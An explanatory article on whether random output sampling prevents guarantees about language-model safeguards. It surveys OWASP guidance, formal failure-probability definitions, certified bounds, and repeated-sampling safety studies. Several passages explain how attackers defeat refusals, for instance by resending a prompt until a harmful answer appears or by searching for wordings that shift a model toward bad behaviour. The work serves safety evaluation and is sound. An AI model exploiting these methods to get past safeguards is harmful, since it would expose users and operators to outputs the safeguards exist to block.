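# Does random output sampling undermine guarantees about AI model safeguards?

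## What is a guarantee about a model safeguard?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and in most products it picks each piece partly at random. A safeguard is anything meant to stop the model from giving harmful output, such as training the model to refuse or adding a separate filter on its inputs or outputs. Because of the randomness, a model can refuse a harmful request and then answer the identical request a minute later. Security practitioners often cite this as a reason nobody can promise that a safeguard will work.

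An influential version of the claim comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. OWASP (2024) ranked prompt injection first in the 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications. It uses the term for any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including jailbreaking, where the input gets the model to disregard its safety rules. OWASP cited "the stochastic influence at the heart of the way models work" ("stochastic" means random) and concluded that it is unclear whether any fool-proof method of prevention exists. It did not call prevention impossible, and it gave no argument for why randomness would make fool-proof prevention doubtful. It then listed seven measures that reduce the damage, including input and output filters and human approval for risky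 actions.

In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, a short article about randomness, Jose Selvi (2024) of the security consultancy NCC Group showed an application that should have answered "Secure" if an injected instruction worked. It answered "Insecure" on the first try, but when Selvi sent the identical input several more times, the injection succeeded. A tester used to attacks on databases, where the same input always gives the same result, would have stopped after the first try and passed the application as safe. Selvi concluded that testers should repeat each test several times and expect to need more time the less deterministic the model is. The article does not discuss whether a guarantee is possible. Other sources say outright that it is not. In *Beyond guardrails*, for instance, the software company Red Hat objects that a filter built from a second model only adds another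 layer of non-determinism, so "you can never guarantee that something won't slip through".

Others reach a similar conclusion without mentioning chance. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a database can keep commands separate from data, whereas a language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. This argument would apply equally to a model that doesn't sample its output randomly. OWASP similarly advises developers, in the 2026 edition of its guidance, to design the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Respan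 (2026), a vendor of testing tools, reports that OWASP's new entry also mentions the lack of a clean equivalent to the parameterized query, which databases use to separate commands from data.

Either the random sampling of outputs or the attacker's freedom to write the prompt might undermine a guarantee. People who say "no guarantee is possible" do not always have the same cause in mind, nor do they always mean the same thing by "guarantee".

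### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out the rest as a loop. The program computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token according to them, appends it to the text and starts again, until it draws the token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The draw in the middle of that loop is output sampling. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

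p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. The program divides every score z by the temperature T, so that token i gets the probability

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose the first word of an answer can be only one of three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The third token has a 9% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 1.6% at temperature 0.5, and 19% at temperature 2. If that token begins a harmful answer, an operator who raises the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the risk about twelvefold without changing the model.

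As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Greedy decoding is the limiting case, in which the program always takes the most probable next token without a random draw. An operator can also keep the draw and make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates random numbers. The same seed, prompt and settings then give the same answer, provided the arithmetic runs identically. Selvi allows for such cases, describing models as non-deterministic "except in certain specific configurations".

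Developers teach a model to refuse by training it further on harmful requests, which shifts these probabilities toward the tokens of a refusal and away from those of a compliant answer. The resulting tendency to refuse can be strong or weak, and one observed refusal is poor evidence of its strength. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt whose greedy answer is a safe refusal, even though 28% of the probability is on harmful continuations that greedy decoding would never reveal.

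A separate filter is a second program that checks the prompt before it reaches the model (an input filter) or the answer before it reaches the user (an output filter), and can block either. Some filters search for forbidden strings. Others are classifiers, which compute a score for a text and block it if the score is above a threshold. Both kinds give the same result for the same text every time, so Red Hat's complaint about stacked non-determinism applies only to filters that sample their output. A deterministic output filter still receives varying text, because the model's answer varies from run to run.

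### The failure probability of a prompt

To say how often a safeguard fails, someone has to decide what counts as failure. Call that the harm judge, written h: it returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Nazeri and colleagues allow it to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and any figure computed with it inherits its mistakes. The failure probability of a prompt x is then the chance that one random output is harmful:

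r(x) = P[h(x, y) = 1], where the system draws y from p(y | x).

The quantity r(x) is the sum of p(y | x) over every output y that the judge labels harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Kapoor and colleagues call it harmful reachability and calculate it up to a fixed answer length.

The value of r(x) depends on the whole configuration, including the model, the temperature, the operator's hidden instructions, the length limit and any filters. If a model gives harmful output to some prompt 2% of the time, and an output filter misses one in ten of those outputs, the user receives harmful output with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. That is r(x) for the deployed system. Under greedy decoding, the model has only one possible output for each prompt, so with deterministic filters r(x) is either 0 or 1.

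Nobody can compute the sum directly for a sampling model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs. So testers draw samples, or explore the more likely branches, and infer r(x) from what they find.

### Averages and worst cases

A safeguard receives many prompts. Angell and colleagues describe safety evaluation as having two axes, the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs for any one input. The quantity r(x) concerns the distribution of outputs. To address the distribution of inputs, one has to specify which prompts matter and how much.

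The average failure rate weights each prompt by how often it comes up. If D(x) is the share of prompt x in a stated distribution D, the average is Σ D(x) r(x). The worst-case failure probability is the largest r(x) over a stated set of prompts S. The numbers below are invented and describe one model at one temperature setting.

| Prompt | Share of use, D(x) | r(x) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
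| A: an everyday question | 98.9% | 0 | 0 |
| B: a harmful request, asked plainly | 1% | 0.0005 | 5.0 per million |
| C: the same request, casually reworded | 0.0999% | 0.01 | 10.0 per million |
| D: the same request, in a wording an attacker searched for | 0.0001% | 0.95 | 0.95 per million |

The average is about 16 harmful outputs per million. The worst case is prompt D, which produces a harmful output with probability 0.95. A press release could accurately quote either figure. Prompt D contributes less to the average than the plainly worded request does, and if users stopped sending it, the average would fall only from 16 to 15 per million. But if attackers shared its wording until it made up 1% of use, displacing everyday questions, the average would rise about six hundredfold with no change to the model.

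An average therefore means little unless one knows what it is taken over. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) considers a stream of prompts, where each prompt is harmful with probability p_h and benign otherwise. Let θ be the mean success probability of attacks on randomly chosen harmful requests. If benign prompts never lead to harm, the average over the whole stream is p_h × θ. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in a thousand is harmful and θ = 0.2. For the same system, an evaluator who tests only harmful prompts would find a failure rate of 20%, while an operator who counts all traffic would find 0.02%.

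### Four possible guarantees

Someone who asks for a guarantee could want any of these:

- **Never harmful:** r(x) = 0 for every prompt that anyone could send.
- **One prompt:** r(x) ≤ ε for a single stated prompt x, where ε is some small number.
- **On average:** the average failure rate over a stated distribution D is at most ε.
- **Every prompt in a set:** r(x) ≤ ε for each x in a stated set S, which is to say that the worst-case failure probability over S is at most ε.

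All but the first of these four guarantees allow some failures. OWASP's "fool-proof" sounds like the first, as does Red Hat's insistence that nothing may slip through. Engineers in other fields rarely promise that much, and the lack of the first guarantee would be a poor reason to conclude that the other three are unattainable. These definitions leave open whether random sampling rules out any of the four.

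The guarantee for every prompt in a set S is stronger than the average one. If no prompt in S fails more often than ε, then no average over prompts from S can exceed ε. An average of at most ε implies only that D(x) r(x) ≤ ε for each prompt, so r(x) ≤ ε / D(x). For prompt D in the table, with an average of 16 per million and a share of one per million, this gives r(x) ≤ 16, which doesn't limit how often the prompt fails because no probability exceeds 1. The average does limit how common bad prompts can be, because prompts with r(x) of at least one half can make up no more than twice the average, here 32 per million of all use.

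A guarantee also needs backing, either from a proof, in which case it is called a certificate, or from a confidence bound, which is a limit computed from test results by a method that errs in at most a stated share of repeated tests. Nazeri and colleagues provide both kinds of backing for the one-prompt case, but their main contribution is a proved lower limit. They search part of the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The unexplored part can only add to this total, so r(x) is at least that large. A lower limit can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but guaranteeing that a safeguard holds requires an upper limit.

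The average may well be the right measure for an operator with a large public service. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. The operator can plan for that, provided future prompts resemble the distribution in the guarantee.

Attackers break that proviso because they search for the prompt with the highest r(x) they can find instead of drawing prompts from D. A guarantee for every prompt in a set S covers them only if S contains the prompts they can write. The never-harmful guarantee also covers them, as the extreme case where S contains every prompt and ε is 0. A one-prompt guarantee covers an attacker who can only resend that prompt, and ε applies to each attempt separately. An average over a collection of known attacks describes attackers who pick at random from that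 collection, which a real attacker has little reason to do.

Kapoor and colleagues measure the largest probability of harmful output over all the prompts an attacker has tried within a budget of q queries, estimating each probability from the model's more likely continuations. With a larger budget, the same search covers more prompts, so the maximum can rise but never fall. It is a worst case only over the prompts that one search reached, and a better search may find a prompt with a higher r(x).

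## Does random sampling rule out a guarantee in principle?

Random sampling rules out the "never harmful" guarantee if nothing restricts which tokens the program can draw. The exponential in the softmax formula is greater than zero for any finite score, so every token in the vocabulary has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so it is positive too. Any string of finite length can then follow any prompt, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020). If the harm judge labels even one string harmful, and that string fits within the length limit, r(x) is above zero for every prompt x, even a harmless one.

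More standard training is unlikely to bring the probability to exactly zero. During training, the loss on each word is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss grows without limit as P approaches 0, which favours models that leave a little probability on every word. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, propose treating a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary.

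However, this argument applies only to the model on its own. If a deterministic filter checks every output, r(x) becomes the total probability of the harmful strings that the filter misses. If the filter missed none, r(x) would be zero even though the model still sampled at random. Real filters do miss some harmful strings, but a fixed rule determines which ones, not random sampling.

### How small a chance is small enough?

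The other three guarantees only require a failure probability of at most ε, and a positive probability can satisfy that. For example, a system could refuse 999,999 times in a million regardless of the prompt, and otherwise pass the prompt to an unrestricted model. Every string would still have a positive probability, yet r(x) would be at most one in a million for every prompt. This shows that random sampling is compatible with a worst-case guarantee, although this system is useless and the hard part is meeting the guarantee with a useful one.

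How small ε needs to be depends on how much people use the system. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and the million queries a day mentioned earlier, the average is one failure a day. If the queries fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Angell and colleagues approximate this chance by multiplying the number of queries by ε, which gives 1. This approximation is accurate only when the product is well below 1. With one failure expected, there is a 37% chance of no failure that day and a 26% chance of two or more. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of ε, still at a million queries a day.

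| ε | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 1% | 97% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 3.6% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.04% |

An operator can also calculate ε from the number of failures it can tolerate. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one failure a year. The service handles 315 million requests a year, so ε has to be about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which the paper rounds to 10⁻⁹.

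They also built a system that samples at random and has proved upper limits in this range. Its purpose is to keep a specialised chatbot on topic. A main model draws an answer y to the prompt x with probability L(y | x). A second, much smaller model, the guide, has trained only on text about the permitted topic and computes its own probability G(y) for the same answer, without seeing the prompt. The system releases the answer only if

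L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a setting that controls how strict the check is. Otherwise it draws again, up to T times, and then abstains. An answer whose probability exceeds the limit never gets out. Any other answer gets out on a given draw with probability L(y | x), which is within the limit by definition. Over T draws, therefore,

P(system outputs y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

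The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every prompt, including an attacker's. Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions, with k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. In all three cases, the proved limit was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic test texts.

But the limit applies to one string at a time. Ten billion different off-topic answers, each with probability 10⁻¹⁰, could have a total probability of 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the limits over every forbidden string, so they have not bounded r(x) itself. The method also reduces usefulness somewhat. The main model answered 73.4% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark. When the researchers counted only correct answers that also passed the check, the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on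 each off-topic test text and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

### Making some outputs impossible

Many systems do not sample from the full vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either way, the program sets every other token's probability to exactly zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so they add up to 1 again.

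At temperature 1, the three tokens from earlier, with scores 2, 1 and 0, have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes the third token, and so does top-p sampling with p = 0.9, because the first two add up to 91%. If every harmful answer began with the third token, r(x) would fall from as much as 9% to zero. With p = 0.95, the third token would remain. Hewitt and colleagues argue that top-p sampling often removes too much. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so p = 0.95 removes every other continuation, including sensible ones like "was". This could help a safeguard, because if the token with probability 0.96 opened a refusal, the answer would always begin with that token.

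But truncation removes tokens for being improbable, whether or not they are harmful, so harmful tokens can remain. Nazeri and colleagues found an unlikely opening token that consistently ranked among the ten most probable and led to harmful answers. They also proved that r(x) was above zero for one prompt with sampling limited to the top 20 tokens at temperature 0.4, but their lower bound was only about 8 × 10⁻³². Truncation also leaves too many answers to check them all, since ten choices at each step allow up to 10¹⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens.

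A constrained output format excludes strings according to a rule the developer writes. Together AI, which hosts models, explains in its documentation that at each step a program works out which tokens would keep the output valid and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity. Softmax turns those scores into probabilities of zero, so the sampler cannot pick those tokens. Red Hat (2025) describes the same masking in vLLM, a program for running language models, which updates the list of permitted tokens after each token it generates. In *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), OpenAI offered developers outputs that reliably follow a format they supply.

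Suppose a bank's model can output only one of twenty approved replies, and the harm judge rates none of them harmful in any context. Then r(x) = 0 for every prompt at every temperature, so the "never harmful" guarantee holds even though the model still chooses among the replies at random. The guarantee would not hold if the format had a free-text field, since the model could write anything there. It would also not hold if context could make an approved reply harmful, as when replying "approve" releases a fraudulent payment.

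### A guarantee that comes from randomness

In some fields, a random draw makes a worst-case guarantee possible. Cryptographic software, for example, has to check quickly whether large numbers are prime. One quick check uses a theorem of Fermat: if n is prime and does not divide a, then a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. A simple deterministic test always uses a = 2. It works for most numbers, but not for 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2¹⁰ by 341 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 2³⁴⁰, which is (2¹⁰)³⁴. The test therefore always accepts 341 as prime, and anyone who wants to fool it can submit that number.

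The Miller–Rabin test chooses the number a, called the base, at random in each round. It also makes a stricter check, which uses the fact that for a prime n, only 1 and n − 1 can leave a remainder of 1 when squared. With base 2, the test finds that 2⁸⁵ leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 341, and that 32² = 1024 leaves a remainder of 1. Since 32 is neither 1 nor 340, 341 cannot be prime. However, 50 of the 340 possible bases fail to show this. For any odd composite number above 9, at most about a quarter of the bases fail, so k rounds with independent random bases wrongly accept the number as prime with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. For 40 rounds, this limit is about 10⁻²⁴. It holds even if an adversary chose the number, because the adversary cannot choose the bases.

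*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) showed what happens when software loses that protection. The GNU GMP library started its random number generator from the same state each time, so its bases depended only on the number under test. The researchers constructed a composite number that always passed 15 rounds, the recommended minimum. With truly random bases, its chance of passing would have been at most one in a billion. OpenSSL had a different weakness. It based its default number of rounds on an average error estimate for randomly generated numbers, not on a worst-case bound. The documented error rate was below 2⁻⁸⁰, but the researchers built composites that passed with probability 1/16.

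Some deterministic primality tests never make a mistake, though they tend to be slow. The comparison with language models is also limited, because the Miller–Rabin guarantee rests on a theorem about every composite number, and no comparable theorem limits r(x) for an ordinary language model over all prompts. Repetition makes Miller–Rabin more reliable, since a composite number has to pass every round to fool the test, but it helps an attacker who resends a prompt to a chatbot and needs only one harmful answer. Certificates built by randomly perturbing the prompt are closer to Miller–Rabin, because the defender makes the random choices.

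### Taking the random draw away

The mistake in GNU GMP suggests a thought experiment about language models. Suppose an operator tries to remove randomness by computing the seed from the prompt with a hash function, which turns text into a number that changes unpredictably if even one character changes. Each prompt now has one fixed answer, so a tester who sends the same prompt a thousand times will see the same answer every time.

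Now take 1,000 trivial rewordings of a harmful request, differing by a space or a comma, and suppose that each had r(x) = 0.001 under ordinary sampling. The hash gives each rewording what amounts to its own random draw, made once and then frozen. The chance that at least one of them has a harmful answer is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attacker who sent a single prompt 1,000 times under ordinary sampling would have the same 63% chance of success. With a fixed seed, failure depends on the prompt instead of the random draw. The expected average failure rate over the 1,000 rewordings is still 0.001, but the worst-case rate rises from 0.001 to 1 if any of them fails. The attacker can share a failing prompt, and it will work every time for anyone who uses it. However, the operator can also reproduce the failure and block that prompt.

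Greedy decoding removes the random draw differently from a fixed seed. A fixed seed keeps whatever answer the draw selected, so if a model refuses each prompt with a probability of 99.9%, about one prompt in a thousand still gets a harmful answer. Greedy decoding tends to produce the likely refusal on all thousand. This is how the four models that Kapoor and colleagues tested could give no harmful greedy answers to 100 harmful requests while still assigning harmful continuations a probability between 0.002 and 0.211.

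Greedy decoding helps when refusal is the most likely answer, but for some prompts the most probable continuation is harmful, and greedy decoding then produces it every time. This can happen even when the model would usually refuse under sampling. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.4, "Sorry" with probability 0.3 and "I" with probability 0.3, and that only "Sure" leads to a harmful answer. A sampling model refuses 60% of the time, while greedy decoding always picks "Sure" and never refuses. Angell and colleagues tested five models on harmful requests that nobody had reworded to get past a safeguard, and found at least one harmful greedy answer from each model.

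The argument that every string is possible doesn't apply to greedy decoding, which allows only one answer to each prompt. But a "never harmful" guarantee would still require showing that the answer to every prompt is harmless. There are as many possible 100-token prompts as 100-token answers, far too many to check one by one.

### From a tiny chance to a likely one

Prompts raise a more serious theoretical objection. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any positive probability of behaving badly, some prompt makes it behave badly with high probability. A small r(x) on ordinary prompts would then not protect against an attacker.

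One analysis treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes these weights, much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If the two components produce sufficiently different text, each additional sentence of a suitable prompt can multiply the odds of the bad component by some factor on average. If α is one in a million and the factor is e, about 2.7, fourteen sentences are enough to bring the odds to even, because e¹⁴ is slightly more than a million. Reducing α to one in a trillion would only double the required length to 28 sentences.

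Real models may not split into two such components, although Wolf and colleagues report experiments on the LLaMA models that partly support the idea. If they are right, removing the random draw would not help much, because greedy decoding would also tend to follow the bad component once a prompt had made it dominant. The proof covers a model whose whole output distribution shifts with the prompt, so it does not apply to the guide in Emde and colleagues' system, which never receives the prompt, or to an output format that the developer fixed in advance.

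## How often does the same prompt get both a refusal and a harmful answer?

Angell and colleagues tested whether a prompt gets mixed results by sending it many times unchanged. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, including one for a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. Five open models, all trained to refuse such requests, each answered every request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1, giving nearly 16 million answers in total. A small language model trained to judge harm scored each answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers counted 0.75 or more as harmful.

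| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to only one of 313 requests. Over 10,000 draws, 56 of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Passing a single test per prompt is therefore weak evidence of safety. If r(x) is 0.01, a tester who sends the prompt once will see nothing wrong 99% of the time. A 63% chance of seeing a failure requires 100 draws, or 10,000 if r(x) is 0.0001.

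However, the percentages in the right-hand column are shares of requests, not failure rates. A request counts once whether 1 or 9,000 of its 10,000 answers were harmful. If one answer in 10,000 was harmful, the 95% confidence interval for r(x) runs from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. The percentages also depend on the number of draws. A model that samples from its full vocabulary has a positive r(x) for every prompt, so with enough draws its percentage would reach 100%.

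The number of draws can change which model looks safer. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 draws each, 11% got at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% from Qwen2.5-7B. After 10,000 draws on the full set, Llama had the higher percentage. Angell and colleagues report that the order changed after about 1,000 draws.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A has r(x) = 0.1 for 20 requests out of 100 and 0 for the rest. Model B has r(x) = 0.1 for 10 requests, 0.001 for another 60 and 0 for the other 30. After 100 draws per request, about 20 requests have produced a harmful answer from A and about 16 from B. After 10,000 draws, the figures are 20 and 70. But B's average failure rate is 1.1%, about half of A's 2%. An operator who cares about the total number of harmful answers should therefore prefer B, even though it looks far worse in a table like the one above.

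With so many draws, a judge that wrongly flagged even one harmless answer in 10,000 would inflate the count considerably. But people who read the answers also find mixed results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) drew 100 answers to each of 50 unmodified requests at temperature 0.8, the default in the program it used. Manual inspection found at least one successful answer for about 42% of the requests. Automated evaluation methods gave sharply different success rates for the same answers.

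Angell and colleagues tested small models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, and no separate filter checked the answers, so their percentages can't be carried over to a large commercial system. The percentages also apply only to the exact wording of each request, because they found that innocent rewording could change r(x) by several orders of magnitude.

### How the answers divide

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) drew far fewer answers but measured how evenly they split. Each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help with warnings, or compliance.

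Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its answers that carry the most common label:

stability index = (answers with the most common label) / (all answers to the prompt).

One request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliant ones, so its index is 10/20 = 0.5. An index of 1 means every answer had the same label. The index measures consistency, not safety, since a model that always complied would also score 1.

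Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got more than one label across their 20 answers, including prompts whose answers varied only between refusal and partial help. The average across the four models was 24.9%. It falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The 11.4% is the share of prompts that got at least one fully compliant answer and at least one that wasn't. Even this share isn't due to chance alone, because the 20 answers came from four different temperatures.

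Larsen also compared the five answers at each temperature separately. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose five answers received more than one label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

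The mean stability index fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. At temperature 1, 81% of prompts still got the same label for all five answers. For the other 19%, an average of about 1.5 of the five answers had a different label from the majority.

More variation did not mean more harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of its answers. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help anyone. Answers varied most on topics where people disagree about what counts as harm. The mean index was 0.568 for the 112 prompts about copyrighted material and 0.990 for the 15 about self-harm.

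To judge how reliable a single test is, Larsen calculated how often one randomly chosen answer has the same label as the majority of answers to that prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, the labels matched 92.5% of the time over all temperatures, 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that single tests misclassify about 7.5% of prompts. But the chance of picking an answer with the majority label equals the majority's share of the answers, so these figures are the same as the mean stability index.

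Agreement with the majority is also too lenient a standard for a safeguard. If a prompt gets 18 refusals and 2 harmful answers, a single test that shows a refusal counts as correct, although r(x), the probability of a harmful answer, is probably near 10%. Larsen recommends sampling at least three responses per prompt, which raises agreement to 95.1%. But when the probability of a harmful answer is 10%, all three responses will still be refusals about 73% of the time.

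### Counting failures per answer

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, set out to estimate the failure probability itself. The method comes from reliability engineering, where testers put components under stress to make rare faults appear sooner. It treats every answer as an independent trial that fails with probability r. The number of failures k in N answers then follows a binomial distribution:

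P(k failures) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × rᵏ × (1 − r)^(N − k).

The natural estimate of r is k/N. Its standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is √(r(1 − r)/N). If r is 5%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 100 answers and about 5 points with 20.

Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Broadwater also ran a conventional test with three answers per prompt at temperature 0, on which Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. With 100 answers to the same prompts at the same temperature, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

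"Failure" here includes harmful answers, gibberish, and answers that give no direct harmful instructions but never explicitly refuse. Most of Gemma's failures were of this last kind, and most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. Only 5.4% of Gemma's answers and 1.3% of GPT-OSS's were harmful.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models. It can hide which prompts fail occasionally, but drawing more answers can't explain why the overall results look so much worse, because three answers per prompt give a noisier estimate of the average failure rate, not a systematically lower one. The conventional test gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for a missing refusal and nothing for harmful or incoherent text. Scored this way, Gemma's 100-answer results come to about 0.88, compared with 0.978 in the conventional test. The conventional test had 270 answers, so chance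 is unlikely to explain the gap. The scoring or some other part of the set-up probably differed between the two runs.

The binomial model also fits poorly at temperature 0. Broadwater warns that repeated answers may be correlated, which would make the estimates less certain than the formula implies. Under greedy decoding, 100 answers to one prompt should be nearly identical. Gemma's 19.5% failure rate could therefore mean that about a fifth of the prompts fail nearly every time, with little random variation between answers to the same prompt.

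The results at higher temperatures also give no sign that the random draw was the main problem. Three of the models failed about as often at temperature 0.8 as at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

### Variation at temperature 0

At temperature 0, 5–12% of Larsen's prompts got mixed labels, even though greedy decoding is supposed to give one answer per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

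Some of the mixed labels came from randomness in the judge, which sampled its output at temperature 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled the answers inconsistently for 9 of those prompts. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of the model's 81 mixed results. If it was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 50 of the 81, though nine cases are too few for a precise estimate. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of the 643 prompts that got five identical answers.

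The differences in the texts must have another cause. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces them to rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

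Computing a token's score involves many such additions. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, split up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. If the two leading tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one comes first. The model then continues from the new token, so the rest of the answer can change completely.

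Given exactly the same set of requests, a language model server would return exactly the same answers, but a user can't see or control what other people are sending. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that a language model's answers vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the results were identical to the last bit.

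Later work identifies other sources of variation. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the choice of part can depend on the other requests in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how small rounding differences spread through a model's layers and from one token to the next. The type and number of processors and the number format can also change greedy answers, according to research summarised in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). The problem persisted in November 2026, when *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) described identical prompts that produced different greedy answers alone and in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random draw.

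For a prompt with nearly tied tokens, r(x) can therefore lie between 0 and 1 even under greedy decoding, because server traffic, rather than a random draw, can change the output. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how much this affects refusals. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of 1 to 32. The batch changed 0.51% of the safety labels assigned by an automated scorer. One reviewer then read 63 candidate cases and found only 17 genuine changes in behaviour. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had misclassified. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

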